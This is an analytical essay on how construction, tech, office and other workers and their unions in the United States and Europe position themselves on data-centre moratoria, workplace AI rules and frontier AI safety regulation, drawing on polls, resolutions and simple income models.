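Most data centre jobs are in construction. Virginia has the largest cluster of data centres in the world. GMU CARE's *Data Centers in Virginia* (2026), using figures from JLARC, the state legislature's research commission, reports that up to 1,500 people work on a single site at the height of construction, but a typical finished data centre employs about 50. Georgia's state auditor first credited a tax exemption with all the jobs at data centres, GPB (2026) reports. The Georgia Department of Audits and Accounts' *Data Center Tax Exemption Summary* (2025) now credits it with only 30% of them, because the other data centres would exist anyway.

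| Estimate | Construction jobs | Operations jobs |
|---|---|---|
| Virginia, annual average | 59,000 | 15,000 |
| Georgia, before the correction | 28,350 | 5,471 |
| Georgia, after the correction | 8,505 | 1,641 |

The corrected Georgia figures are the right ones for deciding whether to keep the tax exemption, but the original figures are a better guide to the effects of a moratorium, which would stop new sites regardless of what attracted the developers. The original figures still overstate the eventual job losses, because some workers would find other construction work.

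National estimates are less reliable. A group formed by Meta projected that data centres would create 4.7 million temporary construction jobs, according to CBS News. The whole American construction industry employed about 8.3 million people in June 2026, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics, so the projection probably adds up jobs over many years or includes suppliers.

Plautz reports that data centres account for nearly 30% of the value of all construction, while Bloomberg Law reports 2.3% of construction spending. The lower figure is more plausible. Bloomberg Law puts private spending on data centres at $50 billion, which would be 2.3% of a total of about $2.2 trillion. The 30% may refer to a narrower category of buildings.

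Data centres matter far more to some unions than to the industry as a whole. Officials told Levy that data centres provide at least 40% of the hours worked by members of the building trades council in Columbus, Ohio, and at least half for an electricians' local in Washington, D.C. A boilermakers' local in Pennsylvania had recruited no apprentices for four years but is now assembling a class of more than 200, partly because data centres need power plants.

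Critics often say that these jobs are temporary. "The construction industry is about a string of temporary jobs," Jason Shedlock, president of Maine's building trades council, told Plautz. The Cleveland Building Trades Council's *Statement of Principles on Data Centers* (2026) says that construction lasts four to six years on average, while JLARC says a building takes 12 to 18 months. Both figures could be right if the council means whole campuses.

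Shedlock's point changes how a moratorium would hurt an electrician. Every project ends sooner or later, so income depends on how quickly the next one starts. Suppose a job lasts 15 months, which means a 6.7% chance each month that it ends, and an electrician without work has a 60% chance each month of finding more. In the long run,

share of time out of work = 6.7 ÷ (6.7 + 60) = 10%.

If data centres provide half of the openings and a moratorium removes them, the 60% falls to 30% and the share rises to about 18%. The electrician keeps the current job but has good reason to fear its end. The real increase could be smaller if other builders hired the idle crews, or larger if those crews all competed for the remaining work.

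Permanent data centre jobs give local workers less reason to resist regulation. Brookings' *New evidence on data center employment effects* compares places that got a data centre with places where developers announced one but cancelled it. A typical county that got one gained roughly 100 to 200 jobs, and wages did not change. This is a good comparison because data centres tend to go to counties that were already growing, but the data end in 2024 and miss much of the recent boom.

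### Do construction workers agree with their unions?

All these statements come from organisations. Only about 11% of construction workers belong to a union, and union members may disagree with their leaders. There seems to be no published poll of construction workers on the moratorium or on AI regulation.

A Harris Poll of construction workers in six states, conducted for an employers' association, shows why union leaders' statements are a poor substitute for data on members' views. Building unions want public projects to favour union labour, yet 73% of union members agreed that the federal government should be free to choose contractors for "best value for taxpayers" and not for union affiliation, according to Construction Executive's *Study Shows Nonunion Construction Workers Built the GOP Coalition* (2026). The gap between leaders and members is probably smaller than this result suggests,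 because the question's wording encouraged agreement and the sponsor opposes union preferences. The published highlights do not mention data centres.

Some union officials disagree about members' long-term interests. In Portside's *It’s Time for Labor To Join the Fight Against Data Centers* (2026), the veteran organiser Stephen Lerner recalls that union workers in Washington moved to building the city's metro in the 1970s and 1980s, and that non-union firms took over more of the other work. Lerner expects data centres to repeat this. If so, members would lose work now under a moratorium, but it might protect the union's share of construction later. Members with mortgages may still care more about their next job.

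Building workers can also fear AI while resisting restrictions on data centres. Marc Poulos, an official of the operating engineers' union in Illinois, worries that AI will concentrate power in a few wealthy executives and believes nobody can stop the loss of jobs. Yet he wants the state to restore tax incentives for data centres and weaken its biometric privacy law, according to the Daily Herald's *How to regulate data centers in Illinois*. Anyone who inferred his policy views from a poll that asked only whether he was worried about AI would get them wrong.

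### A construction ban and a testing rule threaten different jobs

Requiring developers to test powerful models would barely affect the electrician's work, because construction could continue during the tests. The jobs at risk would be at AI companies, where a failed test could delay a product. Under a construction moratorium, those companies could keep developing models in existing data centres while the electrician waited for work. Testing would threaten building jobs only indirectly, for example if it made AI less profitable and companies therefore built fewer data centres.

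A building union's opposition to the moratorium therefore doesn't show that it opposes safety regulation. The public also seems to view data centres and AI regulation as separate issues. Between March and July 2026, opposition to a local data centre rose from 49% to 61%, according to Jacobin's *The Fight Over Data Centers Is Dividing the Labor Movement* (2026), while the Annenberg Public Policy Center found that views on AI regulation barely changed.

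### People who build AI

The prediction for a programmer at an AI company depends on how she is paid. Suppose she thinks she has a 26.4% chance of losing her job to AI within two years, the average Hartley and colleagues report for developers who use AI at work. If all of that risk comes from unreleased models and builds up evenly, a six-month pause in development would lower it by a quarter, or 6.6 percentage points. If her ratio of wages to out-of-work income is the same as the payroll clerk's, that reduction is worth about 5.9% of her income.

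A programmer at an AI company who fears automation might gain from a pause in AI development, but AI companies often pay partly in shares. If shares make up a third of her income, a fall of more than about 18% in their value during the pause would outweigh her gain. She might also lose her job if the company laid off staff. A programmer at a bank who had the same fears but no such shares would have more reason to support the pause. Averaging the views of all software developers could hide this difference. A testing rule that delayed a model by two weeks would matter little to either programmer.

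Some AI staff have publicly supported safety regulation. In September 2024, more than 100 current and former employees of leading AI companies, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind, urged California Governor Newsom to sign SB 1047. The bill would have required developers of the largest models to take precautions against catastrophic harm and to be able to shut the models down. OpenAI itself had opposed the bill, which Newsom vetoed.

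In November 2025, more than 1,000 Amazon employees signed an open letter that criticised the company's rush into AI and asked for a say in how Amazon uses it. This is closer to a demand for workplace AI rules than to one for safety regulation.

Signatories are not a representative sample of Amazon's workforce of about 1.5 million, since people who sign a letter presumably care more than their colleagues. Former employees can speak out without risking their salaries, while current staff may agree but keep quiet. An anonymous survey of randomly chosen staff would be more informative, especially if it recorded how much of their pay came in shares and asked separately about incident reporting, testing and a pause.

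McManus's argument also applies to these workers. A company that paused alone might only fall behind its rivals, so its staff could oppose pausing alone but support a law that bound every developer. A survey should therefore specify whether a rule would apply to one company or to all.

### Workers who gain from using AI

People who benefit from AI at work might resist regulation even if they don't build AI. In the 2023 British experiment, using ChatGPT for a few writing tasks lowered participants' support for limits on AI, but it could not have made them richer. Russell, Smith and Cousens (2025), in *Views of AI and data centers*, report that half of Americans use AI tools at least once a week and that members of both parties strongly support more regulation. Many regular users probably share that support, but these overall figures don't show whether they are less supportive than non-users.

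Workers can also use AI without gaining from it. A programmer who finishes work in half the time might get a raise or twice as many tasks. Researchers could measure this by having an employer give a new AI tool to randomly chosen teams first, then tracking pay, hours and policy views in every team. Workers whose pay rose would have a self-interested reason to oppose limits on using the tool, but little such reason to oppose incident reporting by its developer. If they opposed both, that would suggest a more general enthusiasm for AI.

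### How well the prediction holds

The building unions' positions fit the model well. They fight bans that would remove their members' work and often accept rules that attach labour standards to it. The model also predicts resistance even from workers who feel safe, and these unions are resisting while work is plentiful, as their umbrella organisation reported record membership in 2025.

However, union leaders have their own reasons to want more construction. McManus told Levy that the union's share of data-centre work was "near and dear to us", and a larger share brings in more members. The letters from AI staff, by contrast, come from individuals. They show that at least some people will support safety regulation that could slow their own industry, but not how common such people are.

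In July 2026, New York Governor Kathy Hochul stopped new permits for very large data centres until the state sets rules for them, according to *New York contractors decry state's data center moratorium, the nation's first* (Thibault, 2026). Researchers could test the prediction on individual building workers by surveying them in New York and a neighbouring state over the following years. If the prospect of losing work drives resistance, New York's electricians should turn against construction bans as their current projects end, while their views on testing AI models stay about the same.

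## What difference do unions make?

The building unions that oppose data-centre bans are defending work their members already have, but office workers exposed to AI rarely have a union to defend theirs. About a third of American government employees belong to a union, compared with only about 6% of private-sector employees. A payroll clerk at a city hall can often ask a union official about new software, but one at a hotel chain almost certainly can't. If unions change how fear of job loss affects people's politics, these two clerks could want different things from government even if they are equally worried.

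### How a union could change what its members want

A union can tell members about a risk they have overlooked. In Spain in 2018, workers' concern about technology was only weakly related to how hard their tasks were to automate. A union official who had seen a demonstration of a new payroll system, for example, could tell payroll staff which of their tasks it can do. If unions inform their members well, job worries should match exposure to automation more closely among members than among non-members.

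But unions also have a reason to pick alarming forecasts, because frightened workers are more likely to join. *Workers' Responses to the Threat of Automation* (Golin and Rauh, 2023) reports that workers who feared automation planned to join a union rather than learn new skills or change occupation. In a speech in April 2026, Liz Shuler, president of the AFL-CIO, cited a bank's projection that AI would displace 7% of America's 163 million workers within a few years. She would probably not have cited a projection of 1%. She put the 7% at 12 million people, according to People's World's *Voters trust unions over corporations to deal with AI*, though the correct figure is 11.4 million.

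Union bargaining could weaken workers' demand for regulation. The payroll clerk in the earlier model would give up about 4.5% of income for a legal limit on adoption that lowered the risk of losing the job from 0.20 to 0.15. Suppose a union contract has already lowered that risk to 0.16. The law would then reduce it by only one more percentage point, which is worth 0.01 × ln(2.5), or about 0.9% of income. If contracts work like this, insecurity should raise support for regulation less among union members than among other workers.

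However, a contract binds only the employer who signs it. If a rival firm replaces its clerks with software and undercuts the unionised firm, the contract may not save anyone's job. Members whose employers have many non-union competitors should therefore still want a law that binds every employer. In People's World's *AFL-CIO’s Shuler*, Shuler argues that workers need both contract protections and strong guardrails, including heavy legal penalties for misusing AI.

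A union might also organise its members to press for what they already want, without changing their opinions. An adoption limit worth $2,240 a year to one clerk would not justify that clerk paying for a $1 million lobbying campaign alone. Two thousand clerks could pay $500 each and still gain more than they paid, but few would volunteer, because those who paid nothing would benefit just as much. Membership dues largely solve this problem. If this were a union's only effect, members and non-members would give pollsters the same answers, and the union's influence would show up in lobbying, turnout and legislation.

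Finally, union leaders choose which policies to push for, and their choice depends on whom they represent. *Unions and the Political Economy of Automation* (Parker, 2022) compares American unions' reactions to an earlier wave of technology. The AFL-CIO and its industrial unions, whose members did many different jobs, cautiously embraced automation even though it displaced some members. The unions expected it to help the wider economy and improve daily work for those who stayed. New York's newspaper typographers, who all did the same job, fought it at great cost and delayed it for more than a decade.

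A payroll clerk in a large mixed union may be like those displaced industrial workers. If 5% of the members do payroll, the other 95% have little reason to strike over payroll software, and some may welcome a system that pays them on time. A union of payroll clerks alone would presumably fight harder. The typographers' resistance ended in 1974 with a contract that let publishers automate and guaranteed the existing printers their jobs, but did nothing for young people who had hoped to become printers.

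### Do members think differently from other workers?

No published study seems to compare union members with similar non-members on AI regulation. The closest evidence is about trade. Kim and Margalit (2017), in *Unions don’t just channel the political preferences of their workers*, surveyed more than 4,000 American workers in 12 industries and found that unions inform their members about trade policy and influence their views on it.

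Protectionist workers might be more likely to join a union in the first place. To address this, *Informed Preferences?* uses differences in whether the law lets workers opt out of a union. Where they cannot opt out, membership includes reluctant people, so self-selection should explain less of any difference between members and non-members. The paper also examines what happened to members' views when a union reversed its position. A shift in their views at that point is good evidence of influence, because the reversal would not change workers' temperaments.

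Kim and Margalit found that self-selection accounted for only about a quarter of the gap in protectionism between union members and comparable non-members. If members were 20 points more protectionist, about 15 of those points would come from the union. Members' views also moved towards the union's position when that position did not match their general ideology.

Unions may have less influence on their members' views about AI testing than about trade. They have campaigned on trade for decades, and members of a car workers' union probably know where it stands, but many members may never have heard their union's position on AI. The Center for Labor and Just Economy's *The Varied Voice of Labor* (2025) describes a survey of 1,634 union members and 1,366 non-union workers from early 2025. Members who did not know about the Biden administration's labour policies were most often in unions that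 had not communicated about federal policy.

A good study of AI would have to measure membership and job worry together. A simple model is

support = a + b × member + c × worry + e × (member × worry) + controls,

where "member" is 1 for union members and 0 for others. The link between worry and support for regulation is c among non-members and c + e among members. Suppose moving from no worry to strong worry raises support by 10 points among non-members and by 4 points among members. Then e is −6, which is what one would expect if contracts partly replace laws. If instead the union persuades relaxed and worried members equally, e is zero and b is positive.

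The controls matter because union members are older on average than other workers and far more likely to work for the government, where few people use AI even though many jobs are exposed. They also differ in their politics. In the same survey, 56% of members reported voting for Kamala Harris in 2024, according to the Center for Labor and a Just Economy, and Democrats and Republicans differ on many kinds of regulation. But adjusting for party may remove part of the union effect, since a union can change how its members vote as well as what they think about AI.

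Fear of automation can also lead workers to join unions. Golin and Rauh found a strong relationship between this fear and the intention to join. If a survey finds more worry among union members, the reason could therefore be that worried workers are more likely to join. Following the same workers before and after they join would help, although many people join when something at work has started to frighten them.

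### What the AFL-CIO asks for

Members' views on AI are largely unknown, but the leaders' demands are on record. In AFL-CIO's *Artificial Intelligence: Principles to Protect Workers* (2025), published that October, the federation set out eight:

- stronger labour rights and more collective bargaining;
- guardrails against harmful uses of AI at work;
- copyright and intellectual property protection;
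- training systems in which unions play a central part;
- a voice for workers in AI research and development;
- transparency and accountability;
- high standards for the AI that governments buy;
- protection of civil rights and democracy.

Most of the detail in the federation's proposals concerns rules for AI at work. Employers would have to get workers' consent before collecting data about them, a human would have to review automated decisions, and workers could appeal decisions on pay, discipline or dismissal. The federation also wants advance notice, income support and retraining for people displaced by AI. It wants employers to negotiate with unions before introducing new technology, which could limit adoption if a union refused to agree.

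The document includes a demand for testing "before and during use", but this refers to systems that might harm workers or the public in ordinary operation, such as software that sets an unsafe pace of work. It contains no proposal for shutdown powers or a pause, and no discussion of AI escaping human control.

Delegates to the federation's convention in June 2026 endorsed the same eight principles, but the resolution they passed, AFL-CIO's *We Want Good Jobs Today and Tomorrow* (2026), is more ambitious about jobs. In October the federation had mostly described what should happen if AI displaced people, but it now promised to use "all available tools", including bargaining and legislation, to prevent job loss. It also demanded a stronger safety net and worker-centred AI laws in every state. The delegates resolved to stop "untested and potentially dangerous technologies", though the measures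 that follow are again mainly about employers and public agencies.

Delegates supported one clear limit on adopting technology, a ban on electronic shelf labels in grocery stores, according to North Shore AFL-CIO's *A Summary of Resolutions Passed at the 30th AFL-CIO Convention*. The labels let a store change its prices without staff replacing paper tags. Delegates objected to the threat to grocery workers' jobs and to "surveillance pricing", the use of customer data to set prices. The objection to surveillance pricing could win the ban more support, because shoppers who would not care about a shelf stacker's hours may well care about being overcharged.

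The federation's choice of workplace AI rules makes sense given its membership. *Why Isn't American Labor Leading the Fight Against AI?* (Mills Rodrigo, 2026) describes a public argument between two affiliated unions. In August an official of an electricians' local defended data centres in the *New York Times*. In September Tyler Turner, president of the Office and Professional Employees International Union, replied that labour should unite against building them because of the technology they make possible. Turner's union represents office staff, including payroll workers. A rule that a human must approve every dismissal benefits office staff without harming electricians, so a federation that includes both can easily support it. Like the industrial unions in Parker's study, the federation has reason to avoid fighting the technology itself.

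*Artificial Intelligence in the Workplace* (2026), a resolution for the August convention of AFSCME, a large public employees' union, says that officials short of money use AI as an excuse to cut services and eliminate jobs. If that is true, limiting AI adoption might not save those jobs, because the budget gap would remain.

### The AFL-CIO's poll

In May 2026 the AFL-CIO published a poll by David Binder Research, along with results from focus groups and other surveys. *New Polling* reports that more than nine in ten respondents supported most of the federation's proposed guardrails, and Shuler called the results "a mandate to deliver". The federation was testing its own agenda, so it had an interest in finding strong support.

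The poll surveyed 1,164 registered voters, including 364 extra union members, according to People's World. The federation describes them as "working people", but registered voters include pensioners and others without a job. The poll is therefore better evidence about the electorate than about workers who fear displacement.

The most popular proposal, with 95% support, was to require a human to make final decisions affecting an individual's employment. A proposal to "fight back against misinformation", which hardly anyone would oppose, had 94% support. The published questions mention no costs. Wording also seems to have affected the results. People's World reports 92% support for guardrails against the misuse of AI at work but 78% for curbs on employers' harmful uses of it, although the two sound like the same policy. It also matters which source is used. 94% thought workers should know if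 AI is monitoring them, but the figure is 85% in The School Leader's *Voters Demand AI Guardrails and Trust Labor to Lead*, which may come from one of the other surveys. Large majorities supported the workplace rules either way, but support was "over nine in ten" only on some questions.

The federation also emphasizes that only 7% of people with jobs said their employer had told them how or when AI monitors their work, while 70% said it had not. Some of that 70% presumably work for employers that don't use AI to monitor work and so have nothing to disclose.

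On trust to deliver protection from AI, 38% of voters gave unions a positive score and 12% a negative one. Unions were well ahead of the Democrats (17%), the Republicans (10%) and employers (6%), but 38% is not a majority, so the federation's claim that people "overwhelmingly trust unions" on this goes too far. In an earlier AFL-CIO survey of 2,473 workers, 51% of those who trusted neither party trusted unions, according to slides published by the transit workers' union ATU. That question was about trust "overall", so respondents may have been thinking of wages rather than AI.

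The poll sampled 364 extra union members, which could have helped show whether members and non-members differ. But the AFL-CIO published little about union households, mainly that they see AI as a threat to privacy and to freedom about equally. A comparison might not have shown much anyway, because when 95% of all voters support a rule, support among members can be almost no higher. A question on which opinion is more divided, such as a robot tax or a pause in AI development, would be more revealing. If voters split evenly on such a question, a gap of about six points between members and non-members would be large enough to rule out chance.

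### Truck drivers

Truck drivers could lose their jobs to driverless trucks, which the company Aurora began using to carry freight between Dallas and Houston in 2025. The Teamsters, the main union for American truck drivers, want the law to require a trained human operator in heavy autonomous vehicles. This requirement would be a strong limit on adoption, because a haulage company that still has to pay an operator saves little by buying the technology. The union also argues that the requirement would keep the roads safe, which may be true, but road safety is not safety regulation in the narrow sense.

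The Teamsters twice helped to get such a bill through California's legislature, turning their members' worry into a demand that most legislators accepted. Governor Newsom vetoed the first bill in September 2023, arguing that the state's Department of Motor Vehicles already had the power to regulate these trucks, and vetoed the second a year later. In April 2025 the department proposed rules that would open the state's roads to heavy autonomous trucks.

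### Actors and writers

Film studios can use AI to copy an actor's face and voice, or to draft a script. Actors and writers went on strike in 2023, partly over AI. The writers' contract lets them use AI if the company agrees, but the company can't require it and must tell writers when it gives them AI-generated material, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026). The actors' union, SAG-AFTRA, won a requirement that studios get an actor's consent before making a digital replica and pay for its use.

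A consent rule does not cover synthetic performers who resemble nobody in particular, because there is no one whose consent the studio needs. SAG-AFTRA addressed this gap in a tentative agreement, reached without a strike in May 2026. People's World reports that the studios agreed not to use such characters unless they bring "unique value to a production". This clause is closer to a limit on adoption than the consent rule is, but a studio will seldom find it hard to argue that its character is unique.

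The actors' union kept supporting legislation after the contracts were signed. In September 2024 Newsom signed two California laws that SAG-AFTRA had supported, one on replicas of living performers and one on replicas of the dead. The AFL-CIO's 2026 resolution also backs the NO FAKES Act, a federal bill against deepfakes. At the June convention the actors' union presented replicas as a problem for everyone, telling delegates that if a company can harvest your data to train a system that may replace you, "this is about you" (*SAG-AFTRA ‘On The Threat Of AI In The Workplace’* (2026)). Actors are a small group, so they need workers in other jobs to see that something similar could happen to them.

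### Nurses

Hospitals use AI to predict which patients will get worse and to decide how many nurses a ward needs. Nurses fear that managers will trust the software over their judgement, or use it to justify a smaller staff. Jamie Brown, president of National Nurses United, told the June convention that the billionaires behind the technology had "every interest in de-skilling and replacing us", Axios reports. Deskilling is closer to qualitative job insecurity than to fear of losing the job, since a nurse may keep the job but only follow the software's instructions.

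Unions' main demand is a rule on AI in the workplace. Delegates resolved that AI should support professional judgement, not replace it. The AFL-CIO, in its principles, asks for a right to override AI decisions without retaliation, especially where lives are at stake. Some states have passed smaller measures, such as Oregon's 2025 law barring AI systems from using the title "nurse".

Since 2004, California has also required hospitals to have a minimum number of nurses per patient, such as one for every two patients in intensive care. Hospitals can buy any software they like, but they cannot use it to go below the minimum. This gives nurses much of the protection that a human-operator rule would give truck drivers. The requirement may have been easier to pass because it was about patients rather than technology. The AFL-CIO wants similar staffing standards adopted more widely, but most American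 nurses still work without them.

### When unions bargain and when they want a law

The different strategies partly reflect how much of the industry each union covers. The big studios negotiate together, and a strike by actors stops most of their productions. In trucking, most companies have no union, and a Teamsters contract with one of them would not bind a start-up in Texas. It makes sense that the actors relied first on a contract and the drivers on a law. But three unions are too few to test the idea, and the actors also wanted a law.

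Journalists have relied heavily on contracts. Between 85 and 90 of the NewsGuild's contracts contain explicit terms on AI, according to Axios' *Inside the AI protections union workers are winning* (2026). When Politico's management introduced inaccurate AI reporting tools without the union's permission, the union forced the company into arbitration, and management then dismantled the tools. Workers at a non-union news site could have complained about the same errors but could not have taken their employer to arbitration. Freelancers and subcontractors may also fall outside these protections, according to *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation*. Yet an editor can probably replace a freelancer with AI more easily than they can replace an employee.

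The American Federation of Teachers (AFT) went further and negotiated directly with AI companies. In September 2026, it and its New York affiliate announced an agreement with Microsoft on legally enforceable privacy and safety standards for schools, after what AFT (2026) called months of negotiation in the absence of meaningful federal and state rules. A similar agreement with Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, followed in November (AFT, 2026). These agreements mainly concern pupils and their data, so they do little to protect teachers' jobs, but they show a union using a contract where it would otherwise have needed a law.

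Unions have meanwhile kept pressing for workplace laws that would cover all workers. In August 2025 the AFL-CIO and other labour groups were working with legislators across the country, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Labor unions mobilize to challenge advance of algorithms in workplaces* (2025). That October California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed a bill that would have stopped employers from relying only on an algorithm to discipline or dismiss someone. CBS News' *California labor unions urge Gov. Newsom to sign AI workplace protections* (2026) describes the unions' next attempt, in September 2026.

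### Where employers have to consult their staff

Many European workers already have a say over technology at work, while American unions must win one in each contract. In Germany, employees can elect a works council whether or not they belong to a union, and the council can block software that can monitor staff until the employer reaches an agreement with the council. Since 2021, works councils have also been able to bring in an outside AI expert at the employer's expense. A German payroll clerk could therefore have a say in new software without joining a union or waiting for a new law.

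British workers have weaker rights. Employers have to set up a general consultation system only if enough employees ask for one. In April 2024 the Trades Union Congress (TUC), Britain's union federation, published its own draft bill on AI at work. Under the bill, employers would have to consult workers before using AI for high-risk decisions such as hiring and dismissal, and workers could ask for a human to review such a decision. The duty to consult would not let workers veto the use of AI, so it would limit adoption only if employers changed their plans in response.

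Bargaining does not seem to simply replace unions' demand for laws. The European Trade Union Confederation, whose members include federations from countries with strong consultation rights, wants an EU directive on algorithmic systems at work. One reason may be that rights differ so much between its members' countries. Another possible reason is that a works council may not understand a system whose supplier keeps the details secret, and only a law can make the supplier explain it.

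Spain and Denmark illustrate both routes. Spain's Riders Law of 2021 grew out of union pressure and talks with employers, and requires companies to tell workers' representatives how algorithms affect working conditions. In Denmark, the union 3F signed a new agreement with Hilfr, a cleaning platform, in 2024. Platform cleaners rarely meet, so they have few chances to discover shared complaints. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* also describes a union "digital clubhouse" where scattered workers can get advice and elect representatives without the employer watching.

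### Have unions supported safety regulation?

A few union leaders have supported rules for the developers of powerful AI. In 2024, SAG-AFTRA backed California's SB 1047, the bill on catastrophic harm that OpenAI opposed. The bill would not have stopped a studio from copying an actor's face, so protecting members' jobs does not easily explain the endorsement. The union may have wanted to establish that AI companies must answer to the state, or its leaders may have been worried about catastrophe. Newsom vetoed SB 1047 less than two weeks after signing the two replica laws, which protected the union members' work.

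The safety laws that followed offer workers a little more. California's SB 53 protects certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks, which a union could support as an ordinary labour right. New York's RAISE Act, which Hochul signed in December 2025, requires large developers to publish safety plans and report serious incidents within 72 hours. Neither law restricts how other employers use AI, so a union that campaigned for either would be showing concern for something other than its members' job security.

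On December 1, 2026, AFT president Weingarten made the clearest union statement in favour of safety regulation. *We Must Keep Humans in Control* (Weingarten, 2026) calls for an immediate pause on developing and deploying frontier AI systems that pose potentially catastrophic risks, until they have enforceable, independently verified safeguards. She also wants to prohibit AI systems from improving themselves without human oversight. In September she had written that warnings of rogue AI agents wiping out humanity were "no longer the stuff of science fiction", according to VitalLaw's *AFT president says ‘AI safety must be the priority’*.

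Weingarten mentions workers' economic security, but her case for the pause rests mainly on the loss of human control and on warnings from people inside AI companies. Her union had also declined to support the moratorium on data centres, which would have helped if the aim were to delay automation by any means. Her position suggests that a union can support the electricians and still ask for a pause in AI development, though this may become harder once someone calculates how many data centres a pause would make unnecessary.

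The AFT's bargaining experience seems to have shaped its demand. Weingarten argues that AI companies' safety commitments should be binding and independently verified, as her union already requires of companies that serve schools. If other unions reason the same way, negotiating over AI at work could make them more interested in safety regulation, even though a good contract reduces the need for workplace laws.

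Members also have money at stake. In the same statement, Weingarten warns that a collapse of the AI boom could damage members' retirement savings, a risk the AFT had asked the US Treasury to investigate in September. A pause in frontier development could easily help cause such a collapse. Mills Rodrigo argues more broadly that workers' financial futures depend partly on AI's success, because AI companies hold up the stock market and more working-class Americans than ever own shares.

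None of this shows what teachers think, because Weingarten made the call in her own name and members may not have read it. But researchers could use it the way Kim and Margalit used the change of position. They could ask AFT members about a pause and compare their answers with those of members of the other big teachers' union, the National Education Association, who do the same work. If support rose among AFT members after December 2026 but not among the other teachers, the union would be the likely reason. Researchers would need a much larger sample than that of *The Varied Voice of Labor*, which surveyed 98 AFT members and 157 from the other union. With so few people, chance alone could produce a gap of 12 points.

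Unions have been more united against federal attempts to override state AI laws. In the Economic Policy Institute's *More than 40 organizations call on Congress to center workers* (2026), the AFL-CIO and several unions, including those for teachers, public employees, communications workers and Hollywood writers, asked Congress to make federal law "a floor, not a ceiling", so that states could add to national protections for workers. Encode AI and the Future of Life Institute, which campaign for AI safety, also signed. Unions and AI safety groups have a common interest because a broad federal override could remove state rules on both dismissal by algorithm and catastrophic risk.

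The letter is therefore weak evidence that unions support safety regulation as such. The FRONTIER Act would test the alliance between unions and the safety movement, because it would limit the states' new safety rules but not their workplace rules. A union that cared only about its members' jobs could accept that, while its allies would have to decide whether the bill's federal safety rules were worth the limits on state ones.
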